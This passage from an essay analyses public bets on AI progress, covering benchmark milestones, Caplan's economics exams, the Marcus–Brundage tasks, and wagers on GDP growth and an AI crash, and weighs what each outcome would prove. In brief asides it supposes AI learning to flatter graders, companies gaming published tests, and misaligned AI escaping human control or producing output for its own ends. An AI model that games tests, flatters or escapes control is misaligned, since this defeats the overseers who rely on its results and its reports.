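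The later record could still help with the economic part of the dispute. In 2021 Christiano said that if AI looked really smart but added little value, he would take that as a sign that Yudkowsky was right. The mathematics of 2026 does look smart, but proofs themselves bring in very little money, so whether it counts in Yudkowsky's favor depends on how much the same models were adding to the economy in other work.

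## Bets on benchmarks, exams and lists of tasks

The Olympiad bet depended heavily on how hard one exam happened to be. Bettors can reduce the role of luck by listing several tests and agreeing how many an AI has to pass, but the number they choose can matter as much as the tests. The result depends on the second easiest test if an AI has to pass two of seven, and on the third hardest if it has to pass eight of ten.

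### Seven milestones by 2026

In April 2022 an online post put the chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" in three to seven years at more than 30%. The AI researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered an even-money bet that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones by the start of 2026. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people can.) Within months Barnett had changed his mind about nearly all of the milestones.

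| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | The trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run using $1 billion of hardware, or 10³⁰ operations | Computing used for training was doubling every six months |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed little insight |
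| Over 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated how hard this was |
| A robot that reliably washes and stacks dishes at close to human speed | Probably still out of reach by 2026 |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most human drivers cover far more than that in a lifetime |

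Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December. When Barnett paid, it wasn't clear that any milestone had been met. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the terms required more than 80% on each of its 57 subjects, and Barnett doubted that GPT-4 had met that requirement. He conceded because he expected to lose and thought that any win would probably be on a technicality.

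In a comment under Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett admitted that "extrapolating past trends reveals that we are expected to lose" unless progress slowed a lot. For example, if the computing power used for training kept doubling every six months, it would grow 128-fold in three and a half years.

The result is therefore weak evidence for the alarming view that Barnett and Besiroglu had set out to challenge. Suppose two or more milestones had a 95% chance of being met if dangerous AI was only a few years away, and an 80% chance if existing trends simply continued. The likelihood ratio would be 1.19, or about a quarter of a bit of evidence. The loss was much stronger evidence that they had forecast the milestones badly.

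One reader argued that because the bet had failed to refute the alarming view, Barnett should now adopt it. Barnett disagreed. Over two years, his median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He still thought that regulation or war could delay that transformation for a long time. The bet alone could not justify a shift of 23 years, but he had also become much more impressed with the technology.

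The odds didn't fit the disagreement either. The post had claimed a chance of just over 30%, but an even-money bet makes sense only for people who think they have at least a 50% chance of winning. Someone might give the alarming view a 30% chance, and put the chance of two milestones being met at 95% if that view is right and 20% if it is wrong. This person gives the milestones a 42.5% chance overall and should refuse the bet. The version with a 2030 deadline was even harder to accept, because the other side had to risk $3,000 to win $1,000, which makes sense only with at least a 75% chance of winning.

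When few people came forward, one reader wondered whether those who talked about short timelines really believed in them. Barnett thought instead that few people had looked closely enough at the benchmarks to see how weak they were, which is a kinder and probably better explanation.

The critics also doubted that some of the milestones had anything to do with danger. One pointed out that an AI might take over every country on Earth and still be unable to wash dishes. The original poster expected only the MMLU and APPS milestones to be met in the future the post described. Barnett was baffled that anyone could think AGI was close while robots still couldn't do housework.

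A reader later noted that AI had met all the benchmark and mathematics milestones on the list, but not the robot or Tesla ones. Barnett was therefore right about the dishwashing robot, but this didn't help him because AI needed to meet only two of the seven milestones. If the terms had required six, he would have won on the same facts.

### Caplan's economics exams

In January 2023, two months before he conceded that bet, Barnett took the optimistic side of another one. The economist Bryan Caplan had given ChatGPT his latest midterm in labour economics, and it had scored 31 out of 100, a D. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett quotes Caplan as saying that the result reinforced his suspicion that enthusiasts cherry-pick AI's best output. Barnett was surprised, because ten years earlier an AI could rarely give even a coherent answer to such a question.

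In *AI Bet!*, Caplan argued from base rates. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and saw little reason to think AI was different. Barnett would win $500 if, by 30 January 2029, an AI of his choice got at least an A− on five of Caplan's six most recent midterms, taking each exam once. Otherwise Caplan would win the same amount. Caplan would grade the exams, but Barnett could appeal to another economist. Caplan had won all 24 of his previous bets.

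Three months later GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Barnett ran the exam separately and gave GPT-4 66, also above the 60 needed for an A.

Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his answers, because he had published them on his blog. Friends assured him that it hadn't. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* describes how he checked by giving it an exam for a course he had never taught before, so there were no old exams for it to learn from. It scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class.

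He had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even chance of an A or a B by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He didn't concede, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and inflation was eroding the value of the money he would have to repay. He had bet at roughly even money, so he should have started out believing he had at least a 50% chance of winning. The A lowered his odds by at least two and a half bits, a much larger change than most people admit to when they lose a bet.

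It had much less effect on Caplan's opinion of what AI would do to the world. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he still scoffs at the idea that AI will cause human extinction.

Caplan can consistently hold both views, because an AI passing an economics exam is weak evidence about the economy and even weaker evidence about extinction. One reader of the bet's original terms joked that what AIs do in school overlaps little with the skills they need on the job, which is close to what Caplan says about human students.

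His base rate is harder to defend. Suppose that 5% of new technologies live up to their promise, and that an A this early had a 50% chance if AI was one of them and a 5% chance if it wasn't. The A should then have raised the probability that AI would live up to its promise from 5% to 34%. Starting from the base rate was reasonable, but another reader pointed out that a person who never updates it will be right at least 95% of the time and miss every technology that matters.

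The exams are also flawed because they partly test whether a student knows what Caplan thinks. One question asked whether a charitable donor should fund an experiment on universal basic income. GPT-4 answered that the experiment could provide useful data. Caplan took off five of the 15 marks, partly because the answer missed what he considered the real point, which was to convince believers that the policy is misguided. A reader wondered whether the next generation of AI would do well on tests by learning to flatter the graders.

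### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The bet between Marcus and Brundage covers much more than exams. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000 that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as things an ordinary adult can do: follow a new film, follow a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Two need an expert's ability: writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The last four, which are at the limit of what people can do, are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

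They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in hardware. This was sensible, given what happened with the dishwashing robot. They also ruled out using ten completely separate systems, since they wanted to know whether AI has become general.

Three of the tasks require work of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel standard. Even if AI does the other seven, Brundage needs at least one of these three to win. One commenter on the terms thought the three went well beyond AGI and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

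Suppose AI has a 40% chance of doing each of the three hardest tasks and a 95% chance of doing each of the other seven, all independent. It does all seven 70% of the time and at least one of the three hardest 78% of the time, so Brundage wins with that combination 55% of the time. He also wins if AI misses one of the seven but does at least two of the three hardest, which adds another 9%. Missing two of the seven and doing all three hardest adds almost nothing. In total he wins 64% of the time, well below the 91% he needs to break even.

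| Chance of each of the seven other tasks | Chance of each of the three hardest | Chance that Brundage wins |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40%, independent | 64% |
| 95% | 40%, but AI does all three or none | 40% |
| 80% | 40%, independent | 31% |
| 95% | 73%, independent | 91% |

The second row matters because an AI that can write a great novel can probably write a great screenplay too. If AI becomes able to do the hardest tasks at the same time, three of them give Brundage no more chances than one would. The last row shows how confident he should have been to take these odds for money. He needed to think that AI would probably reach, within three years, each of three standards that almost no human reaches.

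The odds Marcus accepted show much less about his beliefs, a caveat included in the published terms. His other forecasts are a better guide. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* records that Marcus predicted no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. Taylor judged this prediction correct. Someone who merely thought Brundage had less than a 91% chance of winning would have had no reason to make such a strong prediction.

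### The tasks in late 2026

Marcus, one of the bettors, wrote in September in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero", but he didn't go through the tasks one by one. Taylor thought AI could perhaps already pass the reading task by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published in July, introduced a test based on a complex board game and reported that AI struggles to learn from experience.

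| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film | Probably close, though the judges must decide whether AI knows when to laugh |
| Follow a new novel | Perhaps done by the end of 2025, according to Taylor |
| Biographies and obituaries | Marcus says AI still makes things up |
| New video games | Doubtful, if Epoch AI's board game is a fair guide |
| Legal briefs | Depends on how many briefs in a row must be free of invented cases |
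| Bug-free code | Depends on the program and on how hard the judges look for bugs |
| Pulitzer-calibre books | No agreed success, and the ruling will depend on taste |
| Oscar-calibre screenplays | The same |
| Nobel-calibre discoveries | A case exists if mathematics counts |
| Computer-checkable proofs | Probably within reach by the deadline |

The case for the ninth task rests mainly on AI's mathematical results of 2026. The judges would have to decide whether a mathematical result is a scientific discovery, whether it shifts a paradigm, and how much people helped. One reader suggested in 2024 that a specialised system like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might also qualify. Its developers had just won a Nobel Prize, but the phrase "with little or no human involvement" rules out their part in the work.

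*hurtling through 2026* (2026) forecasts an 80% chance that, by the end of 2026, AI will play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game as well as a typical ten-year-old. The bet's video game task is harder, because an AI must quickly learn almost any new game and solve original puzzles in it.

The difficulty of several tasks depends on how often AI has to succeed. The mathematics task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs, but the bettors softened it after Daniel Litt, who has since conceded his own bet on AI mathematics, raised concerns. An AI now has to translate 20 papers from different areas, using only theorems that are already in computer-checkable libraries or close to them, but it has to succeed on all 20. An AI that succeeds on 95% of papers would have only a 36% chance of passing. To have a 95% chance, it would need to succeed on 99.7% of papers.

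A single success might be enough for other tasks. One reader complained that the terms don't mention repeatability, so somebody could present one lucky legal brief and ignore the failures. If an AI writes a prize-worthy book once in a hundred attempts, it has an 87% chance of writing at least one in 200 attempts. Somebody would still have to find that book among the other 199, and the judges might count the search as human involvement.

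The coding task has a similar gap. Another reader pointed out that 10,000 lines of an operating system are far harder to write than 10,000 lines of a blogging site, and that a line of code can do much more in some programming languages than in others.

The judges' broad discretion should help them deal sensibly with all this. When a reader asked about films that leave a point ambiguous, Marcus replied that he would accept an answer that set out the considerations on each side. But a lenient panel might already pass AI on several tasks and a strict panel on none, even if they agreed about everything the AI had done. Marcus's "approximately zero" may therefore reflect his standards as much as what AI can do.

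It would also be a poor guide to the end of 2027 even if it was fair in September. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most. Todd's own projections for the end of 2026, which assumed that trends would continue, were also too slow. Taylor, however, found that most of the predictions collected for 2025 had overestimated AI. But Taylor added that people who make notable near-term predictions tend to expect impressive results, so that collection leans towards optimists. Todd's review is more recent and covers a wider range of forecasters, and it should make anyone on Marcus's side less confident.

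### Seven out of ten

If the judges decide that AI can do seven of the tasks, Brundage loses, and many people will conclude that the sceptic was right about AI. On the first set of probabilities above, there is a 27% chance that AI does exactly seven tasks, which accounts for about three-quarters of his chance of losing.

We can see what the score would show by comparing those probabilities with a much more sceptical set, in which AI has a 5% chance of doing each of the three hardest tasks and a 50% chance of doing each of the other seven.

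| What a bystander learns | Chance on the optimistic view | Chance on the sceptical view | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage lost | 36% | 99.8% | 2.8 in favor of the sceptical view |
| AI did exactly seven tasks | 27% | 1.5% | 18 in favor of the optimistic view |

Knowing only who won this bet misleads a bystander. Hearing only that Brundage lost should move them about one and a half bits towards the sceptical view, while hearing the score should move them more than four bits the other way.

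The exact ratios depend on the probabilities I have assumed, but the problem doesn't. Any threshold ignores how far above or below it the result falls, so this bet treats seven tasks the same as none and eight the same as ten. Brundage's threshold is very high, so he can lose the bet even if he was much closer to the truth than most sceptics were in 2024. Losing would still be fair evidence that he had been overconfident.

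Which seven tasks AI had done would also matter. If it did everything except the three prize-level tasks, it would match competent people across a wide range of mental work, but not the very best. Many people would call such a system AGI. Marcus and Brundage agree that doing eight of the ten would be strong evidence that AI had become general, but they don't say that stopping at seven would be strong evidence against it.

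Early forecasts also depended on the threshold. Around the time the bet began, forecasters on Metaculus gave Brundage only a 17% chance of winning, but a 96% chance that AI would reach more than two of the achievements Marcus had proposed before 2030. Depending on which number they saw, a reader could have taken the forecasters for sceptics or enthusiasts.

### Tests that become targets

Once a list of tests is published, companies also know what to train for. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. One reader of the Marcus–Brundage terms thought AI was especially exposed to this, because companies seeking profit race to beat the latest test and will game it if they can.

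The worry applies most to fixed sets of questions. Barnett and Besiroglu excluded results from any AI trained on the test questions, but a company can follow that rule and still train its AI on thousands of similar ones. A high score is then good evidence that the AI can answer questions of that kind, but much weaker evidence that it can do anything else. Barnett has pointed out that when AI does well on a benchmark, somebody usually invents a harder one. He thought there was a "huge gap" between doing well on a handful of benchmarks and reshaping the economy.

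New material is the best protection against memorized answers. Caplan's exam for a new course was a better test than his old one, and Marcus and Brundage ask for films and novels that the AI has never seen. They allow some tailoring to each task, reasoning that people also study before writing a screenplay. This seems fair, but it means an AI could pass because a company had worked hard on those ten tasks in particular.

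### What the tasks leave out about danger

The tasks matter to the argument about AI risk only if an AI that can do them is also likely to be able to do dangerous things, or to escape human control. Understanding a novel, for example, puts nobody in danger by itself. Programming has the clearest connection to these risks, since an AI that reliably writes large programs may also be good at attacking them. Writing obituaries or screenplays has very little connection to them.

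Early in 2025, Brundage made a separate prediction that it seemed AI would become capable that year of causing a very serious incident, with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths. Taylor judged this likely false. The prediction was bolder and more relevant to risk than anything in the bet, but harder to judge, because an AI can have a dangerous ability for some time before anyone uses it. The ten tasks won't settle whether Brundage was wrong or only early, because an AI that can't write a prize-winning book could still help someone break into a hospital's computers.

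## Bets on economic growth, jobs and an AI crash

Bets on growth, jobs or revenue are harder to game than bets on benchmarks, because a company can train an AI for a published list of tasks but can't easily train one to raise a whole country's output. They are also less direct tests of whether AI is dangerous, because an AI could be very capable for years before it had much effect on output.

### Fifteen percent in a year

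In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll used X to propose a bet about whether AI will soon cause explosive growth. Within two days he and four other people had agreed on the terms, which *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win.

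The fast-growth side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it needs a 20% chance of winning to break even. At 2% annual growth, output per person takes about seven years to rise by 15%. Others have since joined the bet. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) listed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson on Moll's. It gave Moll's own stake as $80,000 against $20,000, up from $40,000 against $10,000, at the same 4 to 1 odds.

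Two clauses close loopholes, one for each side. The first measures growth from the previous peak in output per person, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count. Suppose a pandemic cuts output per person by 15%, and the economy recovers fully within a year. Output per person has then grown by 17.6% from its low point, and a bet on ordinary yearly growth would pay MacAskill's side for a recovery that had nothing to do with AI.

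This protects Moll and barely disadvantages his opponents. If output fell by 10% and AI then raised it by 25% in a year, output would be only 12.5% above the old peak. But if it kept growing at that pace for one more quarter, it would be 19% above the peak and the fast-growth side would win.

Under the second clause, which MacAskill posted, only human beings count as people. Official statistics might one day include AI systems in the population. If there were then as many AI workers as humans, output could double while output per "person" stayed the same.

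The fast-growth side could still win the bet because of a catastrophe rather than prosperity. If a catastrophe killed a fifth of Americans but machines kept most of the economy going, so that output fell by only 5%, output per survivor would be 19% higher.

### Why output may lag behind ability

MacAskill's side has a serious argument from growth theory. In standard models, each extra machine adds less output than the one before because the number of workers is limited. If AI can do the workers' jobs, building more machines also adds workers, and the extra output can be used to build still more machines. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds that growth models often predict explosive growth by default once AI can replace human labour at most or all tasks. It also finds that regulation could be enough to prevent this.

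Moll accepts the theory. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, write that an ordinary textbook model can produce a growth explosion from innocuous-looking numbers. They doubt that the real economy will meet the conditions, and they list five that must all hold:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI can make, rather than on scarce materials or on services they want from a human.
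- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

If these were independent, each would need to be about 72% likely for there to be a 20% chance that all five hold. They probably aren't independent, since an AI that could automate the whole economy could presumably automate research too. This dependence helps the fast-growth side.

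The list shows how little the bet has to do with AI's abilities. Moll and Imas think an explosion in capabilities is already happening. They consider 4–5% annual growth a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than 10%, and point out that 4.7% would double output in 15 years. So if growth reached 8% in 2033, Moll would win the bet even though AI had changed the economy more than he expected. He could also win because AI was dangerous, if cyberattacks did enough damage to hold growth down.

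Forecasts of double-digit growth are common among AI insiders. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has said that AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year. Research from his own company treats growth of 15% as an extreme case. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, modelled three scenarios for 2030. Growth reaches 15% only in the one they call extreme, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. (The extreme scenario might narrowly miss the bet's threshold in 2030, because some of the growth would come from a larger population, but the bet runs for three more years.)

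Suppose MacAskill's view implies a 20% chance of a year with 15% growth, the lowest probability that would justify his side of the bet, and Moll's implies a 2% chance. If such a year occurs, the likelihood ratio is 10, or more than three bits of evidence for MacAskill's view. If it doesn't, which is the more likely result on both views, the ratio is 98/80, which is very weak evidence for Moll's view (about 0.3 bits).

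It probably wouldn't end the argument either. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a blog post that sides with Moll, repeats its author's quip that a bet is "a tax on bullshit" but concludes that neither side is bluffing. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the two groups stay far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground, perhaps because they started with different beliefs rather than because they disagree about AI. A third of a bit of evidence would change such beliefs only slightly.

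### DeBoer's seventeen conditions

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, who thinks people have lost their minds about AI, offered to bet Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, $5,000 that the US economy would stay "normal" for three years. He chose economic statistics because terms like AGI "let people move the goalposts endlessly" (quoted in Kling, *AI and the Economy*). He would win only if all 17 of his conditions, which Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists in full, were true on 14 February 2029.

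| Subject | Number of conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 3 | Unemployment is at most 18%; no occupational category has lost half its jobs |
| Growth and productivity | 2 | Real GDP is between 30% lower and 35% higher than in February 2026 |
| Prices and markets | 2 | The S&P 500 share index is between 60% lower and 225% higher |
| Companies | 2 | The five largest make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value |
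| White-collar work | 4 | Employment in professional and business services has fallen by at most 35% |
| Inequality | 4 | The top 1% receive less than 35% of income |

DeBoer required all 17 conditions because an economic revolution could take many forms. AI might put millions out of work or cause a boom that made a few people enormously rich, and a bet on unemployment alone would miss the boom. Several of the conditions therefore have both upper and lower limits.

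The rule also gives him 17 ways to lose. If the conditions were independent and each had a 97% chance of holding, he would win only 60% of the time. Traders on Manifold gave him a 61% chance of winning that month, and the economist Arnold Kling gave him about 60%.

Traders could also bet on each condition separately. According to an early comment on Manifold, a single condition typically traded at about 90%. Seventeen independent conditions at 90% would all hold 17% of the time, so the 61% makes sense only if traders expected the conditions to fail together. That expectation is reasonable, since a slump deep enough to push unemployment above 18% would probably violate several other conditions.

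The condition on occupations looked weakest, at 71%. How likely it is to fail depends on what deBoer meant by a "category". The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into 23 major groups, and it is hard to imagine any of those losing half its jobs by 2029. But the Bureau also tracks roughly 800 narrow occupations. If each had a one in a thousand chance of losing half its jobs, and those chances were independent, there would be a 55% chance that at least one did. One trader suggested interpreters and translators, whose work AI already does well. If half of those jobs disappeared, deBoer could lose $5,000 even if the rest of the economy stayed as he predicted.

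He could also win in an economy that almost nobody would call normal, such as one with unemployment as high as 17%. The GDP condition would also allow growth of 10% a year for three years, but another condition limits productivity growth to 20% over the whole period, so output couldn't rise much more than that unless people worked many more hours.

In a comment under Kling's post, deBoer defends the wide limits by pointing out that unemployment had reached about 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. He found it difficult to set thresholds that a different catastrophe wouldn't breach. Narrow limits would let an ordinary recession count as an AI revolution, but wide ones can miss a large effect of AI. He could have reduced the problem by comparing occupations that use a lot of AI with ones that don't, but such comparisons are much harder for a judge to settle.

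### Alexander's reply

Alexander didn't accept the three-year version. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes his reply that his median date for AGI was the early 2030s, that large economic effects might take a few more years, and that he would take the same bet for 2036. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), an interview summary, reports that deBoer called this reply a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes an extravagant claim and retreats to a more modest one when pressed.

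The charge seems unfair to Alexander. In *My AI Opinions*, published a few months later, he gives a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He also gives a 25% chance that AI would then take less than three years to actually do half of them. If the two are independent, the chance of both is only about 6%, and even then the change might come after February 2029. A smaller disruption could break one of deBoer's conditions, but Alexander had no reason to be very confident that one would happen.

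His counter-offer wasn't especially safe either, because in the scenario he considers most likely, AI reaches that level in 2031 but doesn't automate half of all jobs until the late 2030s, after the 2036 deadline.

DeBoer's terms would have been a better test of other opponents' views. In the same week, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Anyone who believed that should be very surprised by a normal economy in 2029. Kling should not be surprised, because he expects deBoer to win, though he rejects deBoer's scepticism and thinks that many or all of the 17 limits will fall within six or eight years. A normal economy would therefore be strong evidence against Suleyman's view, weak evidence against Alexander's and almost none against Kling's.

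### Feast or famine

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks AI will probably change the world economy dramatically but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad. He and Bryan Caplan therefore made a bet that covers both outcomes. According to Caplan, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, world output is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is about 17%.

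Output has to grow by an average of 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years, whereas at 3% it wouldn't double. Karnofsky believes his side of the bet would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

Caplan and Karnofsky also tried to avoid depending on official statistics. Caplan will judge actual output, including "weird" production that governments might leave out. Karnofsky gives the example of misaligned AI systems that make huge amounts of stuff for their own purposes, without helping or attacking humans. Moll and MacAskill's bet relies on the official US figures, so it might miss such production entirely.

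This lets Caplan judge his own bet, as he readily admits. One reader imagined output reaching 3.99 times its 2024 level, just short of quadrupling. The word "plausible" helps Karnofsky, since he can win without Caplan being sure that output quadrupled, but it also makes the result depend heavily on Caplan's honesty.

A two-sided bet is a good test of whether something extreme will happen, but a poor test of what that will be. Suppose one view holds that powerful AI will stay under human control, and another that it will escape that control. The probabilities below are illustrative.

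| What a bystander learns | Chance if AI stays under control | Chance if AI escapes control | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky won | 32% | 32% | 1 |
| Output quadrupled | 30% | 12% | 2.5 in favor of control |
| Output halved | 2% | 20% | 10 in favor of escape |

Somebody who heard only that Karnofsky had won would learn nothing about which view was right. Knowing why he won might not settle the question either. In his own example, output would quadruple because AI had escaped human control. The terms also don't require AI to be the cause, so he would win if a nuclear war halved world output.

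### A crash measured by revenue

Remmelt and Marcus's bet on an AI crash by the end of 2026 has a simpler problem, which is that both of them thought Remmelt would probably lose. Remmelt wins if at least two of three conditions are met: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's for either year is below $400 million, or Nvidia's data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter. He risked $5,000 to win $25,000, so he needed about a 17% chance of winning to break even. He put his chance at roughly 25%, and Marcus put it at about 4%.

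With less than a month to go, Remmelt has almost certainly lost. By late 2025, OpenAI was already taking in several billion dollars a quarter, more than the threshold for a whole year. Nvidia would also have to collapse for him to win, but it reported data center revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025, six times the threshold.

We can calculate how much this should count from their stated probabilities. A crash would have favored Remmelt's view by a likelihood ratio of 25/4, or 6.25. No crash favors Marcus's view by a ratio of 96/75, or 1.28, so a bystander who began at even odds should move to 56% confidence in Marcus's view.

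Even that may be too much, because the rule measured the wrong variable. Remmelt expected a crash by 2029, most plausibly in investment, with subscription revenue mostly holding up. He thought AI companies were spending too much on data centers to run products that were becoming commodities. OpenAI runs at a large loss, which fits his account well, but that loss doesn't affect the bet's outcome. If investors lost patience in 2027, he could have been right about the industry and still have lost the bet because of its variable and its date.

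He deserved to lose the money because he had put a 25% chance on a collapse in revenue that didn't follow from his own account of the industry. Marcus thought such a collapse would mostly come from unusual events, like fraud at one of the companies.

The bet barely tests whether AI is dangerous. Both men expected AI to develop more gradually than the people who forecast AGI by 2027 did, and nobody needs to believe in a crash to think AI is safe. Many people who fear AI expect the industry to boom. The economist Tyler Cowen has been asking them for predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as buying Nvidia. High revenue can't count against their view, because they predicted it. A crash wouldn't refute them either, though it might delay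 the danger by leaving companies with less to spend on training.

### What a payment is worth in an extreme world

How much a bet's winnings are worth can depend on why the bettor won. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan describes another bet with Matthew Barnett, on whether world output will grow by at least 30% in a single year before 2043. Caplan realized that $2,000 would be a trivial sum by then if Barnett was right. They therefore set the stakes as amounts of the S&P 500 bought in July 2023, $2,000 worth against $500 worth, so that the payment would grow with the stock market.

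Moll and MacAskill's bet instead adjusts the payments for inflation. This preserves what the money can buy, but an extra $40,000 still matters less to people who have become much richer. If a dollar were worth only half as much to the bettors after a growth explosion, the fast-growth side would need a 33% chance of winning to break even, instead of 20%. Moll's side could also be less sure of winning, because if it lost, it would pay when money mattered less. Inferring a 20% forecast from the 4 to 1 odds therefore assumes that money is equally useful with or without a growth explosion.

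MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks. That may be more useful to him than cash, but the money could arrive after the period when such charities could do the most good.

Remmelt's case is the reverse, because money would have been especially useful to him after an AI market crash. He regarded the bet as a hedge and planned, if the crash came, to pay someone to organize communities against the weakened companies. He could therefore sensibly have taken the bet even if he thought his chance of winning was less than 17%.

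In the worst outcomes, money is worth nothing. If AI kills everyone before 2044, world output has certainly fallen by more than half, and Karnofsky has technically won. But the terms cancel the payment if either man dies, and leave the verdict to three backup judges, who would be dead as well. A person who thinks catastrophe is the likeliest way for output to halve has little reason to bet on it for money, however confident they are. (Caplan gets around this in his bets on extinction by paying the pessimist in advance.)

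We can't conclude much when people who say they fear AI decline these bets. They may not believe what they say, or they may have noticed that they would win only when the money would be no use to them.

### Growth and danger

A bet on economic growth can't separate people who fear AI from people who don't, because both groups are divided over how fast the economy will grow. Some of those who fear AI expect fast growth to end in disaster, while Yudkowsky and others fear loss of control but expect little growth before it. Some people who don't fear AI expect growth to be fast and safe, but a sceptic can also expect AI to spread slowly and do no great harm.

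Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a year of 15% economic growth by 2033 has a 40% chance if AI is going to cause a boom and a 5% chance if it isn't. If booms are equally common in safe and dangerous futures, such a year is not evidence about danger either way. If instead 70% of dangerous futures and only 30% of safe ones begin with a boom, a 15% year has a 29.5% chance in a dangerous future and a 15.5% chance in a safe one. Seeing one would then be a little less than one bit of evidence for danger, and not seeing one would be about a quarter of a bit for safety. Researchers who measured which questions would change people's minds about AI risk also found that questions about near-term economic effects would have little influence.

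Growth arguably deserves to be taken more seriously than this. An AI system that runs factories, banks and power grids can do much more damage than one that only answers questions, and companies give AI such control as they adopt it. Alexander thinks that AI would probably have to be both superhuman and widely used before humans lost any plausible chance of stopping it, unless it became vastly more capable still. On his view, a boom would be a sign that one of these two conditions was being met.

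But regulation and slow adoption can keep output low long after AI becomes very capable. Caplan argues that hundreds of bottlenecks stand between a technology and its effect on output, and that the political ones are the worst. He asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when builders wait a decade for permits. His bet with Barnett requires growth of only 30%, but permits would obstruct that too. He uses nuclear power as his model of what may happen to AI. Alexander also thinks regulation is a strong reason to expect delay, though he notes that it has held back Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years.

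Rules that slow the economic effects of AI don't necessarily slow the dangers. A hospital may need years of approvals before it lets an AI treat patients, but a criminal could use the same AI to attack the hospital without any approval. An AI that escaped from a laboratory could do harm even if it had no customers. Building permit rules for data centers are an exception, because a shortage of computing power would hold back dangerous abilities along with useful ones.

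Economic effects could lag years behind AI's abilities. Alexander's median estimate is that once AI can do most knowledge work, it will take less than four years to become obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields, and ten years to take over half of the jobs it could do. If he is right, the most dangerous systems will probably exist while unemployment and GDP still look fairly ordinary. Someone with his views could therefore lose to deBoer in 2029 and to Moll in 2033 and still have as much reason to fear AI.

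## Bets on human extinction

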